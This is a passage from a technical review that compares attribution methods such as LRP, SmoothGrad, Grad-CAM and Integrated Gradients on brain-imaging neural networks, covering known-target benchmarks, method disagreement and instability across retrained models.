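|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient | 4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

The net effect is smaller in the patient, although the positive route is larger. Both columns describe the network correctly, but only the net effect shows whether the ventricles raised the patient's predicted age. If the real network works like this, the LRP map is weak evidence that enlarged ventricles wrongly raised the prediction.

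Siegel and colleagues list three possible causes of LRP's behaviour: its treatment of negative contributions, a pull towards sharp borders between fluid and tissue, and an exaggerated response to extreme intensities. They have not separated their effects. A more direct test would be to shrink the ventricles in a patient's scan and see whether the predicted age falls, if someone could do this without making the scan unrealistic.

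*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, states that disagreement is informative about the methods only if they share a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, a way of perturbing the input, and a rule for what the model outputs when features are missing. The methods in the multiple sclerosis comparison don't share all of these. Their disagreement is strong evidence that the choice of method can reverse a conclusion, but it doesn't show which method is wrong.

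### Five methods on an Alzheimer's classifier

*A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness* (Chakroborty and Liu, 2026) compares five methods on one pre-trained 3D DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The methods are the plain gradient (which the paper calls backpropagation), guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and two Grad-CAM variants, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM. The paper weights each brain region by its importance in Alzheimer's disease, based on known pathology, and scores how well each map matches those weights.

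The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did best, consistently ranking clinically important regions highly. Grad-CAM++ was unstable and matched the weights poorly. Visual inspection and top-k overlap often missed these differences. Top-k overlap doesn't depend on the order of the top k regions, so a map that ranks the hippocampus first can get the same score as one that ranks it tenth.

Since the network was the same throughout, the differences in alignment come from the methods. But alignment with known pathology doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful map would have scored badly if the network had relied on an unexpected region.

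The methods also group differently in the two studies. Guided backpropagation grouped with Grad-CAM in the multiple sclerosis comparison, but performed about as well as the plain gradient on the Alzheimer's classifier. The studies differ in the task, the network and what they measured, so neither study justifies sorting the methods into fixed groups.

### Studies that found close agreement

Several studies from 2026 report far better agreement. *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations between SHAP and Integrated Gradients of 0.94 in ADNI and 0.96 in OASIS-3, another cohort that includes people with Alzheimer's disease.

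Those numbers are for seven inputs that don't come from the scan: age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and three cognitive test scores. With seven inputs, 0.96 is the highest possible correlation below 1, and it results from swapping two neighbours in the ranking. It would rarely arise by chance, since only 7 of the 5,040 possible orders agree that well. But each scan contained about 2.1 million voxels (128 × 128 × 128), and Brima and colleagues compared the scan maps from Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, another Grad-CAM variant, only by eye in a few people. They list this as a limitation.

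MAC-Net, the network that predicts children's cognitive scores, has many more inputs. Rahman and colleagues used 19 measures of activity during a memory task and a reward task for each of 94 brain regions, or 1,786 features in all. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient ranked these features almost identically, with correlations above 0.996.

The same team reports even closer agreement for functional connectivity. In *Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) predicted three intelligence scores in 5,285 young people. They compared Integrated Gradients, occlusion and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients over many baselines. They compared each pair of methods on each score, making nine comparisons.

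| Measure | Lowest of the nine values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.9990 | Almost the same order overall |
| Kendall's tau | 0.9780 | About 99% of feature pairs in the same order |
| Pearson correlation | 0.9995 | Scores almost exactly on a straight line |
| Jaccard index of the top 100 | 0.9417 | 97 of the top 100 features in common |

The Jaccard index divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either list, here 97 by 103.

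Before training, the researchers cut the 62,128 features to between 2,100 and 2,400, about 3.5% of the total. They call the agreement between methods a "direct mathematical consequence" of this cut, arguing that it removed spurious features and left the methods little room to differ. This explanation remains untested because they compared only the accuracy of networks trained with weaker cuts or no cut, and didn't report how well the methods agreed on them.

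### Why related methods agree

The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. With a baseline of zero, the three methods used on MAC-Net all multiply a feature's value by some version of its gradient:

$$\mathrm{IxG}_j = x_j\,g_j, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_j = x_j\,\bar g_j, \qquad \mathrm{DeepLIFT}_j = x_j\,m_j.$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient at the person's own values, $\bar g_j$ is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to those values, and $m_j$ is DeepLIFT's ratio-based substitute. Ancona and colleagues proved that all three are identical in a linear model, so the scores can differ only to the extent that the network is non-linear.

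A shared baseline is not enough to make the methods agree. In the saturating hippocampus model from the previous section, both methods measured from zero, but Input×Gradient gave zero and Integrated Gradients gave 0.5. The methods' close agreement on MAC-Net therefore suggests that the model behaves almost linearly over the range of its data. Its accuracy is consistent with this, as it explained 27.7% of the variation in total cognition, compared with 24.3% for the best linear model.

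The agreement on connectivity is harder to explain, because occlusion doesn't use gradients. But in a linear model, occlusion also matches Integrated Gradients if both use the same baseline. Rahman and colleagues measured Integrated Gradients from an empirical baseline drawn from the training data, while occlusion set features to zero. If they standardised the features, as they did in a later study, zero is also the training average, so the two baselines are close. The near-identical scores would then mean that the features contribute to the network's output almost independently of one another. That is useful to know about the network, but it does not make the marked connections more likely to matter in the brain.

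The later study, *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (Rahman, Shuva and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial test because it applied Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and the plain gradient to the same networks and features. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient correlated at 0.96 or higher, but the plain gradient gave different results, and the researchers conclude that the rankings depend on the formula. All three methods use gradients, and all were applied to regional measures and connections, so neither property guarantees agreement. Unlike the plain gradient, the two methods that agreed closely both multiply by the feature's value.

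Part of the difference may come from the averaging. The researchers averaged signed scores across people and only then took absolute values. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, the averages are

$$\overline{\mathrm{IG}}_j = \overline{\mathrm{IxG}}_j = w_j\,\bar x_j, \qquad \bar g_j = w_j,$$

where the bars now denote averages over people. Standardised features average close to zero, so most of the contribution cancels and small deviations in $\bar x_j$ decide the ranking. If two features have weights of 3 and 1 and averages of 0.01 and 0.05, the gradient ranks the first feature higher (3 against 1), while both other methods rank the second higher (0.05 against 0.03). Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient still agree because they share the same deviations.

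Averaging may also inflate the agreement in the other studies. The MAC-Net comparison used group rankings, which can match closely even if the methods differ in opposite directions for different people. The two methods could therefore give a clinician different maps of the same patient, even though their group rankings correlate at 0.996.

Shared formulas explain much of the pattern, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be conclusive. The close agreement comes from networks that read regional measurements, connections or clinical data, whereas the conflicts come from convolutional networks that read whole scans. None of these studies reports a rank correlation between Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient on a voxel-based network with one shared baseline, which would show whether the close agreement holds there. None applies LRP's positive-only rules to regional measurements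 either. If a conflict like the one over the ventricles appeared there, it would suggest that the rules cause it, rather than the size of the scan.

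## Which methods find the right region when it is known?

Disagreement between two maps doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. To find out, researchers need a prediction task in which they already know where the useful information is. They can create one by drawing artificial lesions onto scans, or by training the network on unaltered scans to predict something that depends on a single region.

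### Lesions drawn onto scans

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish images with two small, round artificial lesions from images without lesions. The background was either a slice of a real brain scan or a smooth random texture cut to the shape of a brain. The lesions were identical on both backgrounds, and the networks were about 94% and 98% accurate.

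The plain gradient located the lesions fairly well on both backgrounds. Basic LRP did well on the brain slices but less well on the random texture, while guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The gradient and basic LRP also marked lesions in brain slices that had none. Every map has a brightest spot, so a bright spot alone is poor evidence that the network detected something there.

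Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) made the task harder in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. Every slice had three to five lesions, and the network had to decide whether they were round or irregular. If the lesions covered $n$ pixels, they took the map's $n$ highest-scoring pixels and calculated the share that fell inside the lesions. They used only slices that all their networks classified correctly, yet maps from a single method still ranged from very good to very poor. A method that does well on average can therefore mislead a doctor about an individual patient.

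Siegel and colleagues object that an inserted lesion changes the task. The network learns to detect an artificial pattern, and a method that explains how it does so may do worse on the subtle natural differences between brains.

### A target that depends on one region

Siegel and colleagues therefore used about 45,000 unaltered UK Biobank scans and changed what the network had to predict. Although the location of the left hippocampus is known, its volume would be a poor target because it varies with age, head size and the width of the ventricles, so a network could estimate it without looking at the hippocampus. If the map then marked the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them.

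To remove this ambiguity, the researchers corrected ten regional measures for what each shares with the rest of the brain. For a subcortical measure such as hippocampal volume, they started with 99 other subcortical measures and removed all those of the hippocampus itself, on both sides. For a cortical measure, they started with 444 cortical ones. Principal component analysis then summarised these measures as components, each a pattern of variation that many regions share, such as overall brain size. Finally, they used a regression to predict the target measure $y$ from the first $K$ components $c_k$, and kept what was left over:

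$$y_{\text{corrected}} = y - b_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k c_k.$$

The corrected volume is how much larger or smaller a person's hippocampus is than expected from the rest of the brain. The researchers chose $K$ by eye, removing components until the voxels that correlated with the target clustered inside the target region. They removed between 15 and 425 components, depending on the measure. For the hippocampus, the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target rose from 11% to 90%. For the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, it rose from 7% to only 52%.

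The researchers then set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. For the hippocampus, the share of variation that the network explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.72 on full scans to 0.04 on masked scans. For the pallidum, a small structure near the centre of the brain, it fell from 0.74 to zero. The main exception was the brain stem, where $R^2$ was still 0.31, down from 0.77.

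The manuscript describing this test gives the margin around each masked region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the test doesn't show whether the tissue just outside the region holds useful information. This matters because one of the benchmark's measures counts any score more than 2 mm outside the region as misplaced.

### Artificial diseases, lesions and age

Three further stages are closer to real research problems. In the second stage, the networks had to detect two artificial diseases, each defined by two corrected measures. A person had the first disease if the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, had a large surface area and the caudate had a small volume. The second combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers left out people with middling values. The networks were 83% and 80% accurate, although calling everyone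 healthy would have been about 75% accurate.

In the third stage, the network predicted the volume of white matter lesions around the ventricles. An automatic tool had outlined each person's lesions, so the correct location differed from person to person. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this network's performance. Its main results give an $R^2$ range of 0.27 to 0.88, while the methods section and the supplement give 0.93 for the lesion network. The range probably covers only the corrected regional measures, which also run from 0.27 (insular thickness) to 0.88 (caudate volume). That would make 0.93 the right figure for lesions.

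The fourth stage was age prediction, where no one knows which regions a map should mark. Siegel and colleagues compared each map's top 17 regions with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing, and they describe this as a plausibility check.

### How the methods scored

The main measure was relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total score that falls inside the target region $T$:

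$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of voxel $i$. Before calculating it, the researchers smoothed each map and discarded all scores below the 99th percentile, so RMA describes only where the strongest scores are. It also has a blind spot in the artificial diseases. A map that put its entire score on the caudate would get 100%, even if it missed the gyrus rectus completely.

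Two other metrics use the corrected regional measures. The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the target is among the three highest-scoring brain regions. With about 100 regions, a random ranking would succeed about 3% of the time. The false positive rate is the share of maps in which any score outside the target, after widening it by 20 mm, exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores inside the widened target.

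The table gives these rates for eight of the ten measures. The LRP column is for the version that uses the epsilon rule in the last layer and the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) elsewhere. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer.

| Corrected measure | Correlated voxels inside target | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives | Grad-CAM true positives | SmoothGrad true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
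| Pallidum, intensity | 100% | 28% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, intensity | 97% | 48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 99% | 53% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 90% | 68% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 52% | 98% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 60% | 83% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 96% | 32% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 97% | 22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

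SmoothGrad almost always ranked the target among the top three regions. It scored distant tissue higher than the target in 4% of maps on average across the eight measures, compared with 54% for LRP.

In the table, Grad-CAM found four of the eight targets in more than 60% of people and almost never found the other four, although Siegel and colleagues write that it consistently failed. It found the right pallidum in 71% of people but never found the left putamen, even though both are deep structures and the target was mean intensity in both cases. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid raised the success rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%.

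SmoothGrad had a higher RMA than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM tested, and the overall pattern was the same with a 3D DenseNet-121. Input×Gradient also performed strongly, and Siegel and colleagues consider several gradient-based methods reliable. They recommend SmoothGrad over Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT mainly because it needs no baseline, so the benchmark is not evidence that those two methods fail.

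Input×Gradient is the most basic form of LRP, so its success suggests that LRP's trouble comes from the special rules that researchers add. A comparison in the supplement supports this. Two of the four LRP versions used a "flat" rule in the first layer, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its input voxels, whatever their intensity. Changing only this layer lowered the false positive rate for all eight measures. With the alpha-beta rule, the average fell from 54% to 36%. This fits the researchers' suspicion that extreme intensities exaggerate LRP scores, although the rate was still far above SmoothGrad's.

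A simple programming error is an unlikely explanation. Siegel and colleagues used software from researchers close to the original LRP work and discussed the implementation with two of LRP's developers, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek. They conclude that LRP needs rules adapted to brain scans, but they don't reject the approach.

The results matter because researchers often use these two methods. Siegel and colleagues counted the methods in two earlier reviews. In the first, Grad-CAM and its variants made up 23 of 42 uses in brain imaging, and LRP another five. In the second, SmoothGrad appeared only once. The benchmark also gives some reason to prefer SmoothGrad's result for the multiple sclerosis network, which was that the ventricles were less important in patients. That evidence is indirect, because a method that locates a region correctly could still give the wrong difference in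 its importance between two groups.

### Can a score outside the target be correct?

The benchmark treats scores far from the target as errors, but the correction itself makes the rest of the brain useful for a good network's predictions.

Suppose hippocampal volume is $h = g + l$, where $g$ follows overall brain size and $l$ is specific to the hippocampus. The two parts are independent and have equal variance. The corrected target is $l$. A network that measures only the hippocampus can't separate $l$ from $g$. A better network would estimate $g$ from other regions and subtract it from $h$.

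| What the network can see | Best possible $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus only | 0.5 |
| Rest of the brain only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

Training favours the network that uses both. This network computes $h - g$, so its gradients are 1 for $h$ and −1 for $g$, and a faithful gradient map would put half its total score outside the hippocampus. Yet masking the hippocampus would reduce $R^2$ to zero, as it did for most targets in the benchmark. The masking test is strong evidence that the network depends on the target region, but it can't rule out that the network also uses other regions.

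Siegel and colleagues accept in their supplement that predicting a corrected measure requires context from elsewhere, and that scores outside the target may reflect this context. They argue that such context is a technical detail of the model, and that in medicine a method should favour regions directly related to the target. That is a reasonable goal for finding biomarkers, but it is different from faithfulness. The supplement also conflicts with the main text, where they say that any score outside the target can be "confidently interpreted as a failure" of the method.

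The table partly supports this objection. The three measures with the lowest share of correlated voxels inside the target (insular thickness, postcentral thickness and hippocampal volume) also have the three highest false positive rates for LRP. SmoothGrad also has its worst result on postcentral thickness. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from targets that the correction did not completely isolate.

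But context is unlikely to explain all of LRP's false positives. For hippocampal volume, the four versions of LRP had false positive rates between 41% and 72% on the same network, so the differences must come from their rules. LRP also tended to mark high-contrast structures such as the ventricles and the brain stem, even when the target was elsewhere.

SmoothGrad's low rate doesn't prove that the network ignored the rest of the brain either. If the network estimated overall brain size from thousands of voxels, each voxel might have a small score, and the cutoff at the 99th percentile would remove most of them. A more direct test would leave a person's hippocampus unchanged and alter the other regions that LRP marks, while keeping the scan realistic. If the trained network's prediction barely changed, the LRP scores in those regions would be hard to defend.

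Lesions raise a similar problem, because a network may need the surrounding tissue to decide whether a bright spot is a lesion. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* applies a version of SmoothGrad to a network that outlines lesions. On FLAIR scans, positive scores were concentrated inside the lesion and along its edges, but negative scores surrounded it, and the values reached zero only about 44 mm from its border. If that tissue really affects the prediction, a measure that counts only scores inside the lesion as correct would penalise a faithful map.

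### Photographs and brain scans

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a two-dimensional ResNet-50 and 7,769 outlines of the objects in the photographs. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM putting much of their score inside the object and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly. They conclude that LRP's usual rules and Grad-CAM suit photographs but don't transfer well to brain scans.

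The reversal is good evidence that success on photographs doesn't guarantee success on scans. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because several things besides the type of image changed. Most of the brain networks predicted a quantity, whereas the ImageNet network chose a category. An object's outline is also a less certain target than a corrected measure, since a network may recognise a boat partly from the water around it.

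The researchers also processed the maps differently, using absolute scores for brain scans but discarding negative scores for photographs. Discarding them could hurt SmoothGrad in particular, because it removes the scores of pixels that count towards the object by being dark, such as those in a black dog's coat.

Oliveira and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by keeping the final task and the scans the same. They first trained some networks on ImageNet and others to tell men from women in brain scans, then trained all of them to classify the artificial lesions. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans gave better maps. So the mismatch can affect the network itself as well as the explanation method.

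One reason for the reversal may be that some methods mark whatever stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In a second dataset, half of each group had the watermark, which made it useless for telling them apart. A third dataset had no watermarks during training.

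The networks trained with the useful watermark did rely on it, since their area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was no longer a clue. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, the watermark should have scored much higher for these networks than for those that had learned it was useless. But whether the watermark had been useful in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its relative score, while its presence in the test photograph explained 61% to 70% for the same networks. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

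In a photograph, the object often stands out, so a method that favours conspicuous features can score well for the wrong reason. In a brain scan, the dark ventricles stand out but the hippocampus doesn't, which would explain why LRP did better on the ventricles than on low-contrast regions in the brain benchmark.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high values, and trained the networks again. The watermark still scored highly with LRP's alpha-beta rule and with the edge detector, but its score fell with LRP's epsilon rule. The alpha-beta rule therefore seems to follow edges, while the epsilon rule follows pixel values, as expected given its close relation to Input×Gradient.

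Conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation, because Input×Gradient did well on brain scans. Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, so their results don't show whether it is less affected. Some of the scores on the watermark may also be correct, since networks that had never seen a watermark became slightly less accurate when one appeared, which means it did influence their predictions. The clearest evidence against the methods is that their maps changed little between networks that had learned to use the watermark and networks trained on data where it was useless.

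The studies by Budding, Oliveira, Clark and Siegel are not fully independent because Stefan Haufe co-authored all four, so tests by other groups are especially useful.

### Results from other groups

In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) studied networks that identify the task a person is doing from their brain activity. They first made three kinds of simple artificial brain, A, B and C. Some regions were active in only one kind, some in two and some in all three. The correct map for A was A's pattern minus the average of all three patterns. If active regions have a value of 1 and inactive ones 0, a region active only in A scores $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$, a region shared by A and B scores $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, and a region active in all three scores zero.

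They then correlated each attribution map with this correct map, and used a similar approach on real functional MRI data. Models with similar accuracy produced maps of very different quality. Adversarial training adds to the input the small changes that most increase the model's error, so the model learns to predict accurately despite them. It improved the maps of both linear and non-linear models.

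The study measures something different from the UK Biobank benchmark, because the study's correct map describes all the information in the data that distinguishes the three kinds. A network could classify A perfectly from the one region that is active only in A, and a faithful map of that network would leave out the shared regions and score badly. The improvement from adversarial training could mean that the maps became more faithful, that the networks used more of the relevant regions, or both.

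In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a 3D ResNet-34 that distinguishes two kinds of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, with 96% accuracy. They checked whether the highest-scoring voxel was inside the tumour, which would happen by chance about 1.8% of the time. The voxel was inside the tumour in 21.9%, 6.4% and 13.1% of cases at the first three stages of the network. The researchers considered the last stage too coarse to be useful because its grid had only 4 × 4 × 4 cells.

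To get a sharper map from the last stage, the researchers trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the scan from the classifier's internal features. When they applied Grad-CAM to the decoder's output, the highest-scoring voxel was inside the tumour in 80.2% of cases. But this map explains the average brightness of the reconstructed scan, not the diagnosis. The map still located the tumour in 71.7% of cases after they removed the features from the classifier's last stage, but in none after they removed the finer features from the earlier stages. A map can therefore locate a tumour well without directly explaining why the classifier chose one diagnosis over the other.

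The same study also measured how much the classifier's confidence fell when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring 10% of voxels with average values, compared with replacing random voxels. The second-stage map, which found the tumour least often, had the largest average effect, a fall of 0.29 compared with 0.22 for the decoder map. The difference was not statistically significant, but the decoder map did not do measurably better on this test despite locating the tumour much better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods for breast MRI also depended strongly on how the researchers tested them.

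Some older evidence favors the Grad-CAM family. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis describe a study in which class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor, found some regions that human experts also identified, while occlusion missed the relevant regions. However, agreement with experts is a weaker standard than agreement with a known target.

For now, SmoothGrad has the best record at finding known regions in structural MRI, but only on a narrow range of models. Siegel and colleagues tested two convolutional architectures and no transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image directly. They also didn't test functional MRI, so their ranking may not apply to networks that use functional connectivity data. *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a 2026–2028 project at the University of Tübingen, will extend these tests to more architectures and to clinically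 relevant patterns.

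## Why do equally accurate models give different maps?

In the benchmarks with a known target, most of the useful information was confined to one region, which is true of few diseases. In Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus, the neighbouring amygdala and the ventricles tend to change together, so a network can combine them in many different ways and reach about the same accuracy. Retraining the network or changing its design can therefore change the map without making the predictions less accurate.

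### Two regions with nearly the same information

Let $a$ and $b$ be the volumes of the left and right hippocampus, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they correlate with each other at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.6 with the score researchers want to predict. Model A outputs $a$, and model B outputs $b$.

Both models explain 36% of the variation in the score (0.6 squared). Their predictions correlate at 0.95 because they are the two hippocampal volumes. But model A's gradient map is $(1, 0)$ and model B's is $(0, 1)$, so their top-1 overlap is zero. Each map is faithful to its model, but a researcher who saw only model A's map might conclude that the right hippocampus is irrelevant, although it predicts the score as well as the left.

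Many mixtures of the two volumes would do as well. If a model gives $a$ a weight of $w$ and $b$ a weight of $1 - w$, the squared correlation between its output and the score is

$$R^2(w) = \frac{0.36}{1 - 0.1\,w(1-w)}.$$

| Weight of a | Weight of b | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 36.0% |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 35.2% |

In the last row, a higher $b$ lowers the prediction even though $b$ correlates positively with the score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same feature had opposite signs in models of nearly identical accuracy.

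Training could in principle find the best mixture, but it approaches it very slowly. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. For a linear model of $a$ and $b$, the sum of the two weights approaches its best value at a rate of $1 + 0.95$. Their difference approaches zero at a rate of $1 - 0.95$, which is 39 times slower. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 and −0.5, and training stops when the sum has covered 99% of the distance to its best value. The final weights are then 0.75 and −0.14. Starting from −0.5 and 0.5 gives −0.14 and 0.75. Both models explain about 35% of the variation, but their maps rank the two regions in opposite orders.

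Longer training would eventually remove this difference, but researchers often stop early to prevent overfitting, and a deep network has many possible end points.

The name for this situation is the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose error $L$ is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest error $L^*$:

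$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}.$$

Even a perfectly faithful map describes only one, arbitrarily chosen member of this set.

Besides the initial weights, the order of the training examples is also random, and many networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Apicella and colleagues varied each source of randomness separately and trained 100 networks for each, on five standard datasets that included spoken letters, handwritten digits and small photographs. They compared the networks' maps by top-k overlap, using only inputs for which both networks made the same prediction. Changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap most when the inputs were lists of measurements, but the effects of the three sources differed less when the inputs were images.

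In the same experiment, some networks with nearly equal accuracy differed in their answers as well as their maps. On one set of photographs, the networks were about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to half of the photographs, at least two of the near-best networks gave different answers. That is a strict test of agreement with so many networks, since a single differing network is enough to count as disagreement.

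### Ten trainings of one Alzheimer's classifier

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) measured how much retraining a network on brain scans affects its attribution maps. They used 969 structural scans from 344 ADNI participants, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy controls, and reserved 30 people from each group for testing. They trained the same 3D convolutional network ten times with identical settings, changing only the initial weights and other random elements such as scan order.

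The ten networks were only roughly equal in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients and controls. It ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%, with a mean of 86.74%. The gap between the best and the worst corresponds to about four of the 60 people in the test set, although most participants had more than one scan.

The maps differed visibly. Among the guided backpropagation group maps for correctly classified patients, only some highlighted the hippocampus, and a few gave a large share of the score to the cerebellum. To quantify the differences, Eitel and Ritter pooled the scores into atlas regions, merging left and right. They ranked the regions in three ways: by the sum of the absolute scores, by density (that sum divided by the region's size), and by gain (the sum for patients divided by the sum for controls). The table gives the average overlap between trainings in the top 10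 regions.

| Explanation method | Sum | Density | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Input×Gradient | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

The overlap by sum is high largely because some regions are much bigger than others. For example, white matter might have 450,000 voxels with an average score of 0.1, and the hippocampus 7,000 voxels with an average score of 1, giving sums of 45,000 and 7,000. The hippocampal score could quadruple in the next training run, and white matter would still rank higher. Even maps of pure noise would overlap almost completely by sum, because each region's total would be roughly proportional to its size. The 72.6% overlap for Input×Gradient is poor by comparison.

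Ranking regions by density removes the advantage of larger regions. The top regions then included the hippocampus and amygdala, which are plausible for Alzheimer's disease, as well as the basal forebrain and fourth ventricle.

Gain comes closest to what a biomarker study is meant to measure, since it compares patients with controls, but it had the lowest overlap for every method. This may be partly because gain is a ratio, so a small change in the control score can change it a lot. A region that scores 4 in patients and 1 in controls has a gain of 4, but if the control score falls to 0.5 when the model is retrained, the gain doubles. Eitel and Ritter suggest a similar cause, that the maps of healthy controls contain little relevance to divide by.

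These figures probably understate the variation in one respect. The atlas merged left and right, so a network that switched from the left hippocampus to the right, which is how models A and B differ, would keep the same top-10 list.

All four methods explained the same ten networks, so the gap between 46.4% and 78.0% by gain must come from the methods. Eitel and Ritter prefer methods that give similar maps after retraining. But a method that responds only weakly to what each network learned would also give similar maps, even if the networks relied on different regions.

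### What averaging hides

Eitel and Ritter made a map for each person, but the distances and images they report are for maps averaged over many people. Attribution studies of functional connectivity have also mostly reported group averages, as Bhat and colleagues point out. It is possible to estimate how much instability such averages hide. Let $r_1$ be the correlation between two networks' maps of the same person. If each map consists of a pattern common to everyone plus deviations that are independent between people and between networks, the correlation between group maps of $n$ people is

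$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}.$$

With $r_1 = 0.3$ and $n = 30$, the group maps correlate at 0.93, even though the two networks' maps of any one patient look quite different.

Averaging maps across people reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a deviation that appears in everyone's map, such as a network consistently relying more on the amygdala than the hippocampus. The visible differences between the group maps in the Alzheimer's experiment are therefore more likely to reflect consistent differences between the networks, or in how a method responds to them, than noise in single maps.

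### Has the network changed, or only the map?

One earlier experiment was better designed to answer this question. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease from ADNI grey matter maps, in which each voxel holds the probability that the tissue there is grey matter. They then froze the network and searched for a mask, a small and smooth set of voxels that would make the network classify patients as healthy if their grey matter were restored. Where $X(u)$ is the original value of voxel $u$ and $m(u)$ is the mask, the altered scan is

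$$X'(u) = m(u)\,X(u) + \big(1 - m(u)\big).$$

A mask value of 1 leaves the voxel alone, and a value of 0 raises its grey matter probability to 1.

The researchers summed each mask within each of 120 atlas regions and compared these totals using cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if two masks are spread over the regions in the same proportions and 0 if they share no region.

| What changed | Similarity of the masks |
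|---|---|
| The scan session, for the same patient and network | 0.94 |
| The patient, for the same network | 0.80 |
| The network's initial weights | 0.69 |
| The initial weights and the split of the data | 0.65 |

The masks hardly changed between sessions, so the method is fairly repeatable. Retraining changed them more than switching to another patient did. Changing the data split as well made little further difference. The networks from the five splits had similar balanced accuracies on the test set, between 0.86 and 0.90. The comparison is slightly uneven because the masks in the first two rows were for single scans, while those in the last two were for groups and used much weaker penalties on size and roughness.

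The team also varied four settings of the mask search. Moving a setting to the next value generally left the similarity at 0.90 or higher, but one extreme value reduced it to about 0.32–0.37. These settings belong to the explanation method, so the experiment doesn't show how the network's own settings affect its map.

The strongest evidence that networks trained on the same data can depend on different regions comes from exchanging masks between them. A mask could lower the average probability of Alzheimer's disease that its own network gave patients to below one in a million. When Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues applied masks from one training to a network from another, that network still gave the patients an average probability of 0.82. If both networks had depended on the same regions and their masks had differed only by chance, a mask that reversed one network's diagnosis should have had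 a large effect on the other.

As with occlusion, the altered scans are unlike real ones, so each mask may reflect an unusual sensitivity in its network rather than the regions the network normally uses. Even then, the networks would respond differently to the same change, which noise in the explanation method can't explain.

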